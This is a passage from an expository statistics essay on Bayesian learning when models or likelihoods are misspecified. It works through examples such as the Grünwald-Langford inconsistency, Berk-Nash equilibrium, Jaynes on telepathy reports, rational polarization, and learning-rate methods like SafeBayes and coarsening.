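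In general, when a model has one unknown parameter, the posterior variance is approximately 1/(nV), where V is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum. But the estimate's actual variance across samples is J/(nV²), where J is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood at that point. If the model is correct, J equals V and the two variances agree. In the example, V is 1 and J is σ². Double counting has a similar effect. Someone who treats ten copies of each measurement as independent gets intervals that are too narrow by a factor of √10, so her 95% intervals contain the true value about 46% of the time.

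This coverage is for the closest value in the model, which here is also the true one. When no value in the model is true, as with the coin, the posterior can shrink around the closest value and exclude the truth.

### When the closest model doesn't win

An agent with a misspecified model may never end up with the best model it has. Grünwald and Langford constructed such a case in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*.

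The task is to predict a label, 0 or 1, from an infinite row of features that are also 0 or 1. Each *classifier* copies one feature. The good classifier copies a feature that differs from the label 20% of the time, at random. Each example is also randomly either easy or hard. All the other features match the label on easy examples, while on hard ones each independently has a 1/2 chance of matching it. The bad classifiers copy these features, so if 70% of examples are hard, each bad classifier is wrong 35% of the time.

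Applying Bayes' rule requires turning classifiers into likelihoods. Grünwald and Langford do this by assuming that each classifier has an unknown error rate that is the same for every example. The resulting model is misspecified because the labels also depend on whether an example is easy or hard, which the other features reveal.

After 1,000 examples, about 700 of them hard, a given bad classifier has a chance of about 2^−700 of having made no mistakes. But there are infinitely many bad classifiers, so one of the first 2^700 or so will probably be error-free. The prior falls slowly, roughly as 1/k for the kth classifier, so this error-free classifier has a prior of about 2^−700. The good classifier has made about 200 mistakes, and even with its error rate set to 20%, its likelihood is only about 2^−722. The error-free classifier's likelihood is 1, so its posterior is larger by a factor of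 about 2^22, or four million, ignoring terms that matter less and less as the data increase. It will soon start making mistakes, but by then another bad classifier further down the list will be error-free.

Grünwald and Langford prove that the probability of choosing a bad classifier in this way approaches 1. When the good classifier is wrong 20% of the time, the method's error rate can be as high as about 36%. Averaging predictions over the whole posterior instead of picking the most probable classifier doesn't help if the bad classifiers do slightly worse than a coin toss on hard examples. Giving the good classifier a prior of 0.99 doesn't help either.

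This does not contradict Berk, even though the good classifier with an error rate of 20% has the smallest KL divergence of all the available models. The theorems that guarantee convergence to the closest model assume either that the set of models is simple enough or that it contains every average of its members, and neither is true here. The data would eventually eliminate the lucky classifiers on any finite list, but this list is infinite, and new ones turn up as fast as the data eliminate the old. The failure also requires a wrong likelihood, because if some classifier and error rate had described the labels correctly, an older theorem by Blackwell and Dubins would have guaranteed success even with an infinite list.

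The example is artificial, and Grünwald and Langford concede that statisticians have mostly used this way of creating likelihoods for other kinds of classifier. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the same failure in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. They simulated a quantity Y that depends on four variables:

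Y = 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise

The Bayesian learner had to find this out when it could use up to 50 variables, or up to 100 in another version. It assumed that the noise always has the same variance. In some simulations that was true, and the learner did very well. In others, a fair coin decided whether each data point had all its variables and Y set to exactly zero or had noise with twice the usual variance. The zero points lie exactly on the correct line and leave the closest model unchanged. But in these simulations the learner put most of its posterior on models with far too many variables, and its predictions were poor and overconfident.

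In a related experiment, the true relationship was a flat line and the learner could fit polynomials with up to 50 terms. With 100 data points, about half of them at zero, it fitted a curve that predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at zero and kept only the noisy ones, the learner did very well.

The complicated models all predict roughly zero at the zero points but disagree elsewhere, so their average is precise at zero and vague everywhere else, which matches the data. No single model in the set can do this, because each assumes the same noise everywhere. The average can therefore give the data a higher probability than the closest single model does, and Bayes' rule then favors the average, even though its predictions of Y are worse when measured by squared error.

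The learner eventually recovered with 50 variables, and needed more data to recover with 100. This is consistent with Berk's theorem, which guarantees convergence but doesn't limit how much data it takes. The trend suggests that the learner would never recover with infinitely many variables, though Grünwald and van Ommen don't prove it. They also call their set-up "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this. In their simulations, they mostly solved the problem by giving the data less weight than Bayes' rule would.

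### Acting on a wrong model

So far the agent has only watched. When it acts, its beliefs affect what it does, and what it does affects which data it sees. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a state in which this process can come to rest. Suppose the agent takes each action x a fraction s(x) of the time. Ignoring any private information it has before it acts, the divergence of a model θ is

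K(θ) = Σ s(x) D(Q(· | x) ‖ Q_θ(· | x))

Here Q(· | x) is the true distribution of results after action x, and Q_θ(· | x) is the distribution the model predicts. A *Berk-Nash equilibrium* is a pattern of actions together with a belief, where the actions are the best ones given the belief and the belief gives positive probability only to models that minimize K. A different pattern of actions would change the weights s(x), so a different model could minimize K.

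Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. They assume that the agent's models don't all give zero probability to something that can happen, since otherwise there may be no equilibrium. Behaviour doesn't always settle down. For example, a monopolist with a wrong model of demand may have no price she would stick to.

One of their examples comes from a story told by Tversky and Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticizes him, and watches him perform again. The two performances are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the instructor's comments have no effect. But he believes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of his comment and random noise. He wants the second performance to be good, but he dislikes lying: criticizing a performance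 s above average, or praising one s below, reduces his utility by 2s.

If he starts out honest, the performances he praises average 0.80 above the mean, and the next ones average 0.80 worse. After he criticizes, the next performance is on average 0.80 better. This is regression to the mean, but his model doesn't allow for it, so he concludes that criticism works better than praise by 1.60. He then starts criticizing everything less than 0.80 above average. Now he praises only excellent performances, so the average drop after praise grows to 1.37 and praise looks even more harmful. The process settles when he criticizes everything less than 0.88 above average, which is 81% of performances. He now believes that praise lowers the next performance by 1.43 and criticism raises it by 0.33. If the penalty for lying were half as large, the process would not settle until he praised almost nobody.

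### Overconfidence

The instructor could discover his mistake by checking whether good performances follow good ones, but an overconfident person may see nothing in the data that reveals his. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2025) applies its results to a version of Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack's 2018 model of overconfidence that unfolds over time. The following example illustrates the problem with invented numbers.

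A manager's weekly output is the sum of her own contribution, her team's contribution and random noise. Her contribution is 50, but she is certain it is 70. Her team contributes 100 if she gives it a workload of 100. More generally, the best workload equals the team's ability, and a workload that differs from that ability by d lowers output by 0.008 × d².

She begins with the correct workload, and output averages 150 when she expected 170. Because she has no doubts about herself, she concludes that the team contributed only 80. A team with an ability of about 82.5 would produce that much with a workload of 100, so she cuts the workload to 82.5. Output falls to about 147.5, which is below the 152.5 she now expects, so she blames the team again. Over the following weeks, her estimate of the team's ability falls to 75 and stays there. With a workload of 75, the team really produces 100 − 0.008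 × 25² = 95, and total output is 145, which matches the 70 + 75 she expects.

She began by overestimating herself by 20 and now underestimates her team by 25. The extra 5 is the loss from choosing the wrong workload, which she also blames on the team. Her model fits the data from this workload perfectly, with a KL divergence of zero, so she could continue forever without finding anything wrong. If she tried a workload of 100 again, she would expect 140 and get 150. But she has no reason to try it, because she thinks it would give her 5 less than her current workload.

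### Whether such errors survive competition

If mistakes like the manager's cost money, people who make them might lose out to people who don't. Ghosh proves that, in the long run, someone who acts alone with a misspecified model does no better than someone with a correct one, and bounds the loss. This finding doesn't extend to situations where the outcome also depends on what other people do.

*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) considers a population in which people meet in pairs to play a game. People with different models can recognize each other, and a model spreads if those who hold it earn more. One application is to competing firms that misjudge how much output affects the price. Suppose two firms can produce a good at no cost, and the price in dollars is 12 minus their total output. If both know this, each produces 4 units and earns $16. Now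 suppose a mistaken firm is certain that each additional unit lowers the price by only 50 cents, and estimates the rest of the demand curve from the prices it sees. When it meets a well-informed rival, it produces 6 units, the rival's best response is to produce 3, and the price is $3. The mistaken firm earns $18 and the rival earns $9. The mistaken firm infers that the price would be $7.50 if nobody produced anything. This estimate fits the price it sees and makes 6 units look like the best choice.

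While mistaken firms are rare, they nearly always meet well-informed ones, so they earn $18 while well-informed firms earn about $16. Once mistaken firms are common, they mostly meet each other and earn only $11.52, but a well-informed firm among them would earn less, $10.24. The mistake can therefore spread and persist, although everyone is poorer than before.

The firm benefits because its mistake commits it to producing a lot, and its rivals have to adapt. In this one game, a firm could get the same advantage from a false belief that it never updated. A fixed belief may not be enough when people play several games and the best commitment varies between them. He and Libgober give conditions under which a wrong model can invade a population whose model is correct only if the people using the wrong model still learn from data. In their example, people have a kind of illusion of control and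 believe that the result depends only on their own choice. By learning how well each choice turns out, they end up making the best commitment in every game.

Learning also makes it harder to predict which models will survive. He and Libgober find cases in which the holders of one model do better than the holders of another, whoever they meet, when the first model is dominant, but the holders of the second do better on average when theirs is dominant. This can't happen with fixed beliefs. Learning makes it possible because holders of the second model learn different things from playing each other than from playing everyone else, and what they learn from each other may help them do better.

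## When the likelihood is itself uncertain

An agent that suspects its likelihoods are wrong can treat them as unknown and learn about them too. This avoids the false certainty that comes from fixing a likelihood at the wrong value. But the agent must then use the same observations to infer both how the world is and how the observations depend on it, and sometimes they can't determine both.

### Test strips without instructions

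A woman wants to know whether her well is polluted, and has a box of test strips of an unknown make. Each strip shows either "polluted" or "clean", and is correct with probability r whichever is true. She doesn't know r, but it is the same for every strip, and the results are independent given r and the state of the well. If r is 1/2, the strips are useless. If r is below 1/2, they are usually wrong, perhaps because the manufacturer printed the colour chart the wrong way round.

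Let f(r) be her prior density for r, whose area over any range is the probability that r lies in that range, and suppose it doesn't depend on the well. If k of n strips show "polluted", in some particular order, the likelihoods are

P(results | polluted) = ∫ r^k (1 − r)^(n − k) f(r) dr

P(results | clean) = ∫ (1 − r)^k r^(n − k) f(r) dr

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Swapping r and 1 − r in the second integral turns it into the first, except that it contains f(1 − r) instead of f(r). So if her prior is symmetric about 1/2, the two likelihoods are equal whatever the strips show. She could use 1,000 strips, see "polluted" 900 times, and have no reason to change her mind about the well. She would have learned a lot about the strips, since r must be close to 0.9 or 0.1. But the well is polluted in one case and clean in the other, and both fit the results equally well.

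Now suppose she trusts the strips a little, and her density is 2r, which gives an average accuracy of 2/3. If all n strips show "polluted", the integrals are 2/(n + 2) for a polluted well and 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)) for a clean one, so the likelihood ratio is n + 1. If she knew that r was 2/3, each strip would double the odds, and the ratio would be 2^n. The first strip doubles the odds either way, because only the average accuracy matters for a single result. After ten strips, the ratio is 11 if she is unsure of r and 1,024 if she knows it. Strips with a reversed chart would also show a long run of "polluted" in a clean well, and she can't rule that out by using more of them.

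When k of n strips show "polluted" and the rest do not, the ratio is (k + 1)/(n − k + 1). If 80% of the strips show "polluted", the ratio is 3 after ten strips and 3.86 after 100, and it stays below 4 however many strips are used. If r were known to be 2/3, 80 "polluted" results out of 100 would give a ratio of 2^60.

Each result also changes her opinion of the strips, in a direction that depends on what she already thought about the well. Suppose she gives pollution a probability of 1%. One "polluted" result doubles the odds of pollution, which raises the probability to about 2%, but it also lowers her estimate of the strips' average accuracy from 0.67 to 0.50. A neighbour who started with the same opinion of the strips but was 99% sure the well was polluted would raise her estimate of their accuracy to 0.75.

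### Two people who never agree

Economists often assume that people who have seen the same evidence for long enough will hold the same beliefs. In the standard argument, which the statistician Leonard Savage gave in 1954, somebody will eventually learn the truth if they give it a positive probability and keep receiving informative signals. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows how much this argument depends on knowing exactly how the signals relate to the truth.

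In the simplest version of their model, the state is A or B, and two people watch the same endless series of signals, each of them a or b. Each person has a prior for the state and a density for how often the signal will be a in each state. Suppose these densities are positive everywhere, and that the fraction of a signals settles at ρ. A person's odds in favour of A then approach

prior odds × f_A(ρ) / f_B(ρ)

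where f_A(ρ) and f_B(ρ) are that person's densities for a frequency of ρ in states A and B. With enough signals, everyone knows ρ almost exactly. What remains is how probable each person had thought that frequency would be in each state, and this ratio is finite. The limit of 4 for the test strips is an example, since (2 × 0.8)/(2 × 0.2) = 4.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that a large disagreement can remain however small people's uncertainty about the signals is. In one of their cases, two people start with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 for A, and the gap never ends up smaller than about 1/3. In an invented example with the test strips, Ann gives pollution a probability of 1/3 and Bob gives it 2/3. Ann is 99% sure that the strips' accuracy is between 74.5% and 75.5%, while Bob is 99% sure that it is between 76.5% and 77.5%. Each spreads the other 1% evenly over every accuracy from 0% to 100%.

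After 100 strips, of which 75 show "polluted", Ann is 99.8% sure that the well is polluted and Bob is 99.9% sure. After 20,000 strips, of which 15,000 show "polluted", Ann is still almost certain, but Bob has gone back to 67%. The results have ruled out the accuracies he expected, leaving only the other 1% of his prior. That part is symmetric about 1/2, so the strips provide no evidence about whether the well is polluted.

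If 77% of the strips had shown "polluted", Bob would have been almost certain and Ann would have gone back to 1/3. Shrinking the 1% and narrowing the two ranges doesn't prevent this disagreement, even if the ranges also move closer together, as long as they don't overlap. Before using any strips, each can be nearly certain that they will learn the truth and that the other won't.

Both now expect about 75% of future strips to show "polluted", as the theorem by Blackwell and Dubins implies, but they disagree about the well, which is what they wanted to know about. Their near-agreement after 100 strips illustrates a general result in the paper. If the uncertainty is small enough, the two people's beliefs stay close for a long time before they separate, because a short series of signals can't reveal the small differences between their models.

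### How fast the tails fall

Bob's reaction seems excessive. Learning that the strips are 75% accurate instead of 77% shouldn't make him wonder whether the colour chart is backwards. He wonders this because he considered every accuracy outside his narrow range equally probable. A more sensible prior would make an accuracy less probable the further it is from the one he expects. His reaction would then depend on how quickly the prior's density falls in its tails.

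Suppose Ann is nearly sure the strips are 60% accurate, Bob is nearly sure they are 90% accurate, and both give a probability of 1/2 to the well being polluted. In the long run, 60% of the strips show "polluted". Ann concludes that the well is polluted. Bob was wrong about the strips in either case. If the well is polluted, their accuracy is 60%, 30 percentage points below what he expected. If it is clean, their accuracy is 40%, 50 points below.

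If Bob's density is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, the smaller error is about 8 × 10^13 times as probable as the larger one, and he agrees with Ann. If his density instead falls with the square of the distance, the ratio is only (0.5/0.3)², or about 2.8, and he reaches only 74%. If he were surer of his 90%, the first ratio would be enormously larger, but the second wouldn't change.

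Acemoglu and colleagues find that this determines the outcome whenever the two people expect different accuracies and their densities shrink around those expectations without changing shape. If f is the shape of the density, y is the smaller error, x is the larger one and m measures how concentrated the density is, lasting disagreement disappears if and only if

f(mx) / f(my) → 0 as m → ∞

This is true of *thin* tails, such as those of the normal and exponential distributions, but not of *fat* tails, which fall only as a power of the distance, like those of the Pareto and t-distributions. (A list in the published article swaps the two cases, but its introduction, its calculations and a 2008 version of the paper all match what is stated here.) Fat tails arise easily. For example, a person who assumes a normal distribution but is unsure of its width may in effect have a t-distribution.

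But the disagreement can be small. If Ann expects 75% and Bob 77%, and 75% of the strips show "polluted", the errors Bob compares are 0.02 and 0.52. Even with the fat-tailed density, the ratio is 26², or 676, and he ends up 99.85% sure. By the general theorem, for any model with known accuracies, *some* arbitrarily small uncertainty produces a lasting disagreement. This is much weaker than the claim that every small uncertainty does.

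People who are unsure of the likelihood can also treat more evidence as weaker evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for traces of nuclear material. Finding it at three sites in a country would strongly suggest a secret weapons programme, but finding it everywhere would suggest that the measurements were wrong.

### Mrs Stewart's cards

Jaynes applied similar reasoning to telepathy in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, part of his book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). In 1954, Soal and Bateman had reported that Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 out of 37,100 cards correctly. With a one-in-five chance on each card, she would be expected to guess about 7,420 correctly, with a standard deviation of 77, so her score was 25.8 standard deviations above the expected value.

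The KL divergence between her success rate of 25.4% and a rate of 20% is about 0.0085 per card, or about 314 over all the cards. The likelihood ratio in favour of a 25.4% chance per card over a 20% chance is therefore about e^314, or 10^136. Jaynes warns that the usual normal approximation would exaggerate this ratio by more than eight orders of magnitude.

He gave telepathy a prior of about 10^−10, which such a ratio should easily overcome. Yet he remained unconvinced, because the calculation compares only telepathy and chance. The experimenters might have made mistakes in their records or left out Mrs Stewart's bad days. She might have used a hidden mirror, or somebody might have invented the results. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anybody intended it. If deception would produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy would, then chance drops out of the comparison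 and

P(telepathy | report) ≈ P(telepathy) / (P(telepathy) + P(deception))

where the probabilities on the right are priors. If deception had a prior of one in 1,000, telepathy ends up with a probability of about one in ten million, and deception is almost certain. Another 37,100 cards from the same experimenters wouldn't change this, because both explanations predict more of the same.

Jaynes exaggerates when he adds that such reports have the opposite effect to the one their authors want. In this example, the report makes telepathy a thousand times more probable, though still very improbable. It would make telepathy less probable only if people were more likely to publish such a report in a world without telepathy than in a world with it. A commenter on *converging and diverging views* (2009), a blog post that reprints a later passage of the book, makes a similar objection. The commenter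 argues that hearing an opponent make a claim shouldn't lower one's confidence in it just because the opponent is dishonest, since even a dishonest person is somewhat more likely to make a claim if it is true.

Deception could have produced any score, so it has to divide its probability among all of them. If it made all 37,101 possible scores equally probable, the actual score would be about 180 times less likely under deception than under a hypothesis that specified Mrs Stewart's success rate in advance. That factor is small compared with the difference between the two priors, and nobody who believed in telepathy had predicted the rate either.

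### Green cheese on the Moon

David Chapman describes a more everyday version in *The probability of green cheese*, on his website Meaningness. An astronomer gets an email from a colleague about a strange explosion in a small crater on the Moon. She points her telescope at the crater. Her spectrometer, which identifies materials by the light they reflect, reports "green cheese, with probability 0.9837".

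She shouldn't believe this, even though the software is sophisticated and well tested. It compares the light with the materials in a database and assumes that nothing has gone wrong on the way to the sensor. Perhaps the cleaner had a cheese sandwich for lunch and dropped a crumb on a lens. That is far more probable than cheese on the Moon, but it doesn't explain the email. If crumbs get onto the lens on one night in a million, and an email like this arrives on one night in 100,000, both will happen by coincidence on one night in 10^11. Then she remembers that it is April Fools' Day. A prank by her team and the colleague would explain both the cheese reading and the email, and it is the better explanation as long as its prior probability is more than 10^−11.

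But Chapman also remembers hearing on the radio that the Chinese space agency had promised Western scientists a "special surprise". The agency might have blown up a cheese bomb in the crater as a joke. This now seems more likely to her than the crumb, so the spectrometer may have been right after all.

He concludes that we can't put a meaningful number on cheese in the crater, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong with an instrument. This is the "none of the above" problem again. The astronomer can still compare the explanations she has thought of, and that comparison is enough to reject 0.9837.

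### Moving further apart on the same report

A report can move people's beliefs further apart if they trust its source to different degrees. XYZ Homework's *Statistical Inference for Everyone* works through an example from Jaynes in which a Mr N announces on television that a common drug is unsafe. All the viewers are certain that he would say this if the drug were unsafe, but they disagree about how likely he would be to say it if the drug were safe.

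| Viewer | Probability that the drug is safe, before | Probability of the claim if the drug is safe | Probability that the drug is safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.032 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.899 |

Viewers A and C agreed before the broadcast and now disagree almost completely, though both applied Bayes' rule correctly. *Rational polarization* occurs when people reason correctly from the same report and end up further apart.

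All three viewers moved in the same direction because each thought Mr N was at least slightly more likely to make the claim if the drug was unsafe. For two people to move in opposite directions, one of them must think he is more likely to make the claim if it is false. A fourth viewer might also start at 0.9 but believe that a rival company pays Mr N to attack good drugs. If she thinks he would make the claim with probability 0.9 about a safe drug and 0.3 about an unsafe one, her probability that the drug is safe rises to 0.96.

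People can polarize even when they agree on the likelihoods. If two people give a hypothesis probabilities of 0.1% and 10%, and both multiply its odds by 100, they end up at about 9% and 92%. If they keep agreeing on the likelihoods and the evidence keeps favouring the hypothesis, their probabilities will converge again. Those of viewers A and C may not, because C expects Mr N to make such claims whatever the facts are.

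Whether C is being reasonable depends on where the 0.99 came from. C is right to ignore Mr N if he has called dozens of safe drugs dangerous, but if C distrusts him only because he attacked a drug that C believes in, C has used the same opinion twice. The woman who gave pollution a probability of 1% could make this mistake with her test strips. A "polluted" result should double the odds of pollution and lower her estimate of the strips' accuracy to 0.505. But if she lowers the estimate first and then uses 0.505 as the likelihood for the same strip, the odds rise by only 2%. If she did this every time, she could dismiss any number of "polluted" results, whereas counting ten of them correctly would raise her probability of pollution from 1% to 10%.

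The prior for deception is easy to get wrong. In the passage reprinted in *converging and diverging views*, Jaynes writes that scientists can trust one another because they report a wrong experiment only about once in a decade, and that nearly all political news is distorted. The statistician Andrew Gelman found the first belief disturbing in *ed jaynes outta control* (2017), and someone who held it would believe far too many experiments.

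People have also made mistakes by distrusting reports too much. Jaynes recalls that when Laplace was young, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky as folklore, because such reports were rare and seemed to conflict with mechanics. But the reports were right, and Laplace and others changed their minds only after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that scientists could examine.

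### Breaking the deadlock

One way to find out whether to trust a source is to test it on questions whose answers are already known. Suppose that the woman with the test strips considers every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally probable, so that the strips can tell her nothing about the well. She first tries m of them on water that she knows to be clean or polluted, and they are all correct. If the next n strips all show "polluted" in the well, the likelihood ratio is

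(m + n)! / (m! n!)

If she has ten strips and uses them all on the well, the ratio is 1. If she uses one on known water and nine on the well, it is 10. If she uses five on each, it is 252, the highest ratio ten strips can give. A uniform density becomes the density 2r used earlier after one correct answer to a known question.

She should test both clean and polluted water, because strips that always showed "clean" would pass every test on bottled water. The known samples also need to resemble the well water, in case something else in it affects the strips. The astronomer could point her telescope at a crater whose rocks are well known. If the spectrometer reports green cheese there too, the fault is probably in the instrument or its software.

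Jaynes himself met with distrust after he and his student G. L. Bretthorst developed a method for estimating frequencies in noisy signals that improved the resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought people would have believed a claim of a 50% improvement, but this claim was so large that they found it easier to suppose he and Bretthorst were charlatans. The two won people over by giving away their programs, so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves.

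The other way is to use sources that don't share their faults. Suppose the woman buys ten kits from ten manufacturers, and her priors for their accuracies are independent, each with density 2r for accuracy r. If she uses one strip from each kit and they all show "polluted", each strip doubles the odds that the well is polluted, so the likelihood ratio is 1,024 instead of the 11 she would get from ten strips of one kit. But if her prior for each kit is symmetric about 1/2, ten kits are as useless as one, since every strip has an even chance of showing "polluted" whatever the state of the well. She would first need to test the kits on water she knows to be clean or polluted.

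Results from independent laboratories could persuade even Jaynes of telepathy. If each laboratory has a one-in-1,000 chance of being deceived, the probability that four are all deceived is 10^−12, a hundredth of his prior for telepathy. Four laboratories with results like Mrs Stewart's would therefore make telepathy about 99% probable, provided that no other laboratories had found nothing and left it unreported. The four would also have to be truly independent, just as the astronomer would have to check her reading with a colleague who isn't in on the joke.

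When people all rely on one source, their agreement may reveal little about it. Huang (2024), in *Learning about Informativeness*, studies a series of investors who each receive a private signal from the same system about whether an investment is good, and who also see what earlier investors chose. The system may be worthless, but the investors have no other source of information, so they act as though it works. An outsider sees only their choices and wants to know whether the system works.

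Suppose a working system's signals are normally distributed with variance 1, centred on +1 if the investment is good and −1 if it is bad, while a worthless system's signals are centred on 0. If the worthless signals have a variance above 1, extreme ones keep leading somebody to break with the consensus, so the choices never settle and the outsider eventually learns that the system is worthless. If their variance is below 1, the investors may settle on one choice whether or not the system works, so they and the outsider may never find out whether it does. If it does work, the investors all end up making the right choice, but they can't become certain that it is right.

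## Corrections for a likelihood that may be wrong

Often a statistician has no questions with known answers on which to test a source, and knows only that every model on her list is wrong somewhere. It is then unclear what the probabilities she gives the models mean. For example, if she is certain that a coin's bias is neither 0.2 nor 0.8, she can't sensibly give each value a probability of 1/2 of being correct.

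### Updating when no model is true

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, let her probabilities answer a different question, namely which model on the list is closest to the truth by KL divergence. They treat the choice of a posterior as a decision. She picks the distribution q over models that minimizes

(average of −ln P(o | model) under q) + D(q ‖ prior)

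The average is high if q favours models that gave the observation a low probability, and the divergence is high if q is far from the prior. In the smoke alarm example from the beginning, the prior probability of fire is 0.01. If she hears the alarm and keeps her prior, the total is 3.87, all of it from the average. If she becomes certain there is a fire, the total is 4.66, nearly all of it from the divergence. The total is lowest, at 3.53, when she gives fire a probability of 0.32, which is also the probability that Bayes' rule gives.

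Bissiri and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of penalties for moving away from the prior, only the KL divergence gives the same posterior whether two observations are used together or one after the other. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the field by Jewson (2026), gives the reason for measuring fit with a logarithm. No other measure both depends only on the probability given to what happened and is lowest on average for someone who states the true probabilities.

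The formula separates parts that Bayes' rule combines, so a statistician can change one and keep the rest. It may still look like a restatement of Bayes' rule, and someone who distrusts a likelihood needn't want this compromise. Jewson accepts that the posterior is valid only for people who agree that the formula measures what matters to them.

### Giving the data less weight

The simplest change is to multiply the measure of fit by a number w, the *learning rate*. The posterior odds are then

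prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^w

The agent in the earlier example tosses a fair coin but allows only for biases of 0.2 and 0.8. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the likelihood ratio is 4^10, or 2^20, so the agent has 20 bits of misleading evidence for 0.8, where each bit doubles the odds. With w = 0.1, only 2 bits remain, or odds of 4 to 1. Setting w = 0 leaves the prior unchanged, and w = 1 is ordinary Bayes. The drawback is that if the bias really is 0.8, an agent using w = 0.1 needs ten times as many tosses as ordinary Bayes to reach the same level of confidence.

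A fixed w only delays the problem. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which amounts to 200 bits of evidence. Setting w = 0.1 reduces this to 20 bits, as many as misled the agent before. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the agent still becomes certain of 0.8, but a tenth as fast. Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, note that in well-behaved models every w above zero eventually leads to the same model, the one closest to the truth. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) adds that with large samples, a range of values of w give practically the same predictive accuracy, so comparing predictions won't reveal the right one.

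A learning rate can still help before the posterior has settled. It can also correct the width of credible intervals. If it shrinks as data arrive, it can keep the posterior from ever reaching certainty. Statisticians have developed separate methods for these purposes.

### Choosing the learning rate

*SafeBayes*, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, looks for a rate at which the models with high posteriors predict well individually. In the experiments described below, it tries rates from 1 down to 1/256. For each rate, it goes through the data in order. Before each update, it calculates the expected loss of a single model drawn at random from the current posterior, where the loss is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the next observation. It then chooses the rate with the lowest total expected loss.

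Ordinary Bayes scores the average prediction instead, which makes a difference when models disagree. If an agent thinks a coin's bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, its average prediction is 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.69 however the coin lands. Predicting with one of the two biases, drawn at random, has an average log loss of 0.92.

Disagreement of this kind misled the learner in the regressions of Grünwald and van Ommen, where complicated models predicted badly but their average gave the data a high probability. The usual Bayesian method sets an unknown quantity such as w to the value that makes the data most probable, but here it tended to choose a value near 1 and didn't improve the predictions. SafeBayes chose about 0.4 in the polynomial example and predicted very well. In the main experiments, it needed about twice as much data as it did when the model was correct, which is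 as good as could be expected because half the points carried almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

SafeBayes wouldn't reliably help the agent with the fair coin. Whatever that agent believes, a bias drawn from its posterior has an expected loss of 0.92 on the next toss, so a low learning rate scores no better than a high one. By this standard, the agent loses nothing by being certain of one bias, because both predict equally badly. But it would lose money on average if it paid 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar on heads.

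Syring and Martin's 2019 method sets w so that 95% credible intervals contain the right value about 95% of the time. A statistician can't check this directly without knowing the right value, so she treats her data as if they were the whole population. She draws many new data sets from them at random, with replacement, calculates an interval from each, and counts how many contain the estimate from the original data. If too few do, she lowers w. In the earlier example, where the model's standard deviation was 1 but the true one was 2, setting w to 1/4 doubles the width of the intervals and raises their coverage from 67% to 95%.

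Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested both methods on simulated regressions. When the amount of noise depended strongly on one variable and there were 400 data points, coverage calibration gave an average w of 0.53, and its 95% regions contained the true coefficients 95% of the time. SafeBayes gave an average of 0.78, and its regions contained them 84% of the time. However, the two methods did about equally well when the misspecification was mild, and Grünwald also designed SafeBayes for a different purpose. Martin helped invent coverage calibration, but he and Wu acknowledge that nobody has proved it works in general.

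A single learning rate, w, can't correct errors of different sizes. Suppose a model of temperature and pressure readings assumes a standard deviation of 1 for both, when the true values are 2 for temperature and 1/2 for pressure. The correct w is 1/4 for the temperature intervals and 4 for the pressure intervals. Using 1/4 for both makes the pressure intervals four times too wide, while using 4 for both makes the temperature intervals so narrow that they contain the true value only 38% of the time. Jewson describes methods that avoid this problem by adjusting the shape of the log-likelihood instead of multiplying all of it by one number.

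### Letting the learning rate fall

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, make w fall as the data increase. They imagine ideal data that come from the model exactly, of which the agent sees a slightly corrupted copy. The agent should then condition on the ideal data being *close* to what it saw, not identical. They measure closeness by KL divergence. If the agent is unsure how large the corruption is, and its uncertainty has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, the result is approximately the same as using

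w = 1/(1 + n/α)

for n observations. The effective number of observations, n × w, never exceeds α.

In the toy example that introduces the method, experimenters want to know whether a coin-like process is fair. They assign a probability of 1/2 to it being fair and spread the rest evenly over all biases. They think uneven conditions might shift the frequency of heads by about 0.02, which corresponds to an α of 1/(2 × 0.02²), or 1,250. Suppose they see 51% heads in 100,000 tosses. Ordinary Bayes gives a fair coin a probability of about one in two million, whereas the *coarsened posterior* gives it 96%. If they see 56% heads, which is well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior for a fair coin is 0.4%.

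Coarsening also helps the agent that allows only for biases of 0.2 and 0.8. A fair coin has a divergence of about 0.22 from each, and if the agent expects errors of that size, α is about 4.5. After 10,000 tosses with 100 more heads than tails, it favours 0.8 by 1.06 to 1, instead of by 2^200 to 1. But if the bias is 0.8, the odds level off at about 42 to 1, however many times the agent tosses the coin. Miller and Dunson concede that their method can leave too much doubt when the model is better than expected. They think this is appropriate if the corruption is real, because some uncertainty about the truth would then remain however much corrupted data the agent collected.

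The method also gives simpler descriptions of data. In one simulation, the data formed two lopsided clusters, but the model allowed only bell-shaped ones. As the sample grew, ordinary Bayes kept adding small clusters to fit the lopsided shapes, while the coarsened posterior continued to favour two clusters.

The agent still has to choose α. Experimenters can at least discuss a tolerated error of 0.02 in the frequency of heads, even if they can't describe what causes the error.

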